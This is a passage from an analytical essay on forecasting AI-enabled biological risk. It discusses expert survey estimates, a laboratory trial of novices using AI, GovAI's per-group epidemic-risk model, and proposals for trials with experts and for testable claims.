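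Timing is a better explanation. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes the condition as AI reaching the score in the first quarter of 2026. The median respondent didn't expect this until after 2030, so respondents had to imagine surprisingly fast progress. They may have pictured an AI model that was also far ahead in other ways, and given 1.5% for that imagined world. When a real model reached the score, people could see what it still couldn't do.

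Safeguards may also have mattered. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Some companies have since strengthened their safeguards, which could justify a figure below 1.5%. But the 0.4% estimate was for both measures together, so AI safeguards alone wouldn't explain a return all the way to 0.3%.

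These explanations are plausible but convenient. After any milestone, people can decide that it meant less than they had thought, and a conditional forecast is supposed to make that harder. It would be unfair to the experts, though, to treat the two surveys as a before-and-after test of the same people, because the institute didn't report one. The institute could settle much of this by asking the original 68 respondents for their current estimates, and asking anyone whose estimate is now well below their earlier one to explain why.

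### What respondents expect from a repeat

The median forecasts for a repeat were 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, far below the 25% that would more than double respondents' estimate of outbreak risk. The middle half of the 2030 forecasts ran from 8% to 15%.

These forecasts may well be too low. By the generous estimate given earlier, better advice on the cloning task alone would have raised the AI arm's completion rate in 2025 to about 11%, the figure that respondents expect in 2030. Hong and colleagues add that people will probably get better at using AI, and that tools built for biology make fewer errors than the general models in their trial. A result of 11% in 2026 wouldn't be surprising, though a jump to 25% still would be.

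The time between the trial and 2028 is also a good reason not to lower an estimate for that year very far. Companies had replaced some of the tested models by the time the results came out. Someone could conclude that AI added little risk in 2025 and still expect it to add a lot by 2028. Some of the 30 people who didn't change their estimates may have thought this way. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, which would give forecasters a trend to extend instead of a single result.

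### Are novices the wrong people to study?

Even a perfect series of trials with novices might miss the main danger. People with some laboratory training should get useful help from AI before novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. They could have been benefiting for years by the time novices start to succeed. On this view, a null result with novices is not reassuring, and a company that waits for a positive result before adding safeguards will add them too late.

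The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts, so even a small chance of success for each could add up. Another is that some experts could already make a dangerous virus without AI, which leaves less for AI to add. GovAI gives this second reason for focusing on non-experts in its model of attacks by one to five people without the backing of a state or terrorist organization. Luca Righetti, who built the model, was also a senior author of Active Site's trial.

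To compare the two sides, the model multiplies five numbers for each group: the number of people, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped, the chance that each tries in a given year, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. For biologists with PhDs and laboratory training, this is 150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 in a million × 20%, or about 0.12% a year.

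The table repeats the calculation for all three groups. The last column assumes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and helps them write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory.

| Group | Number of people | Annual risk without this help | Annual risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03% | 0.69% |
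| Other people | 200 million | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| **Total** | | **0.16%** | **1.14%** |

(GovAI's published totals, 0.15% and about 1.0%, are slightly lower because they come from simulations that allow for uncertainty in each number.)

Both sides can find support here. Without AI's help, the biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk, although the graduates outnumber them by more than 130 to 1. But the biologists account for only about an eighth of the risk that AI adds, while the graduates account for two-thirds. Experts therefore matter most for estimating today's risk, but people closer to Active Site's participants matter most for finding out how much AI adds to it.

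The second conclusion follows partly from the model's assumptions that AI doubles the share of biologists who could make a virus and multiplies the graduates' share by 11. The two sides disagree about whether experts or novices gain more, and no trial has measured this in a wet lab. Another assumption is that better odds of success would make graduates and other people twice as likely to try. Without it, the total would rise to 0.69% instead of 1.14%, so nearly half of the increase depends on something that no laboratory trial can measure.

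A trial with experts would help, but METR expects it to be substantially harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also vary so much that two small groups are hard to compare.

One solution is to have each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. If experts' results on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.7, twenty experts would give about as precise an estimate as 133 experts split between two arms. However, experts who use AI first may learn something that helps them on the second task, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

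The objection is a good reason to run a trial with experts and to avoid treating the null result as proof of safety. Novices are still worth studying, because their ability even without AI was in dispute until the trial measured it. A simple improvement to the next survey would be to ask how estimates of outbreak risk would change if trained biologists, rather than novices, gained a lot from AI.

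### Can a trial refute the claims?

The critics complained that claims about AI and biological weapons could never be proved wrong. Peppin and colleagues made the point more constructively by asking for a sound account of how AI would increase the risk and a robust way to test that account. Forecasting a trial's result and then linking that result to outbreak risk partly provides both.

The trial is most informative about the claim that AI models make novices much more capable in the laboratory. Respondents estimated the size of this effect before the trial tested it, and most of their estimates were too high for the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate makes an improvement of more than about 2.6 times in a typical task unlikely, so a claim that those models gave novices a fivefold improvement was very probably wrong. Claims of this kind can now be tested, as long as people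 state which models, users and tasks they mean.

The next step, from capable novices to an outbreak, is still mostly a matter of opinion. No trial can show whether a 25% completion rate corresponds to a risk of 0.7% rather than 0.4% or 5%. In GovAI's review by six experts and five superforecasters, typical uncertainty about the number of people able to make a virus covered a factor of about 10, but for the annual risk of an epidemic it was about 100. If the sources of uncertainty are independent, learning the number of capable people exactly would only reduce that factor of 100 to about 54 (on a logarithmic scale, √(2² − 1²) is 1.73, and 10 to the power 1.73 is 54). Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from questions such as how many people would try and whether an attack would spread.

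Conditional forecasts can't fill that gap, but they make it harder to hold a view that no evidence could change. Someone who says in advance that a 5% result means a risk of 0.3% and a 25% result means 0.7% has to change their estimate when the result arrives or explain why they didn't. On the evidence so far, people change their estimates in the direction they said they would, though perhaps not by as much. The unexplained return from 1.5% to 0.3% suggests that a commitment can also fail to carry over when different people are asked.

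The complaint still applies to anyone whose estimate would be the same whatever a trial found. Such a person may be reasonable, since someone who worries only about states or laboratory accidents has no reason to care how novices perform. But that person should be able to name some other result that would change the estimate, such as a trial with experts or a test of whether DNA sellers catch suspicious orders. Parry and colleagues could publish how many respondents gave the same risk for every result, and ask those respondents what evidence would change their estimates.
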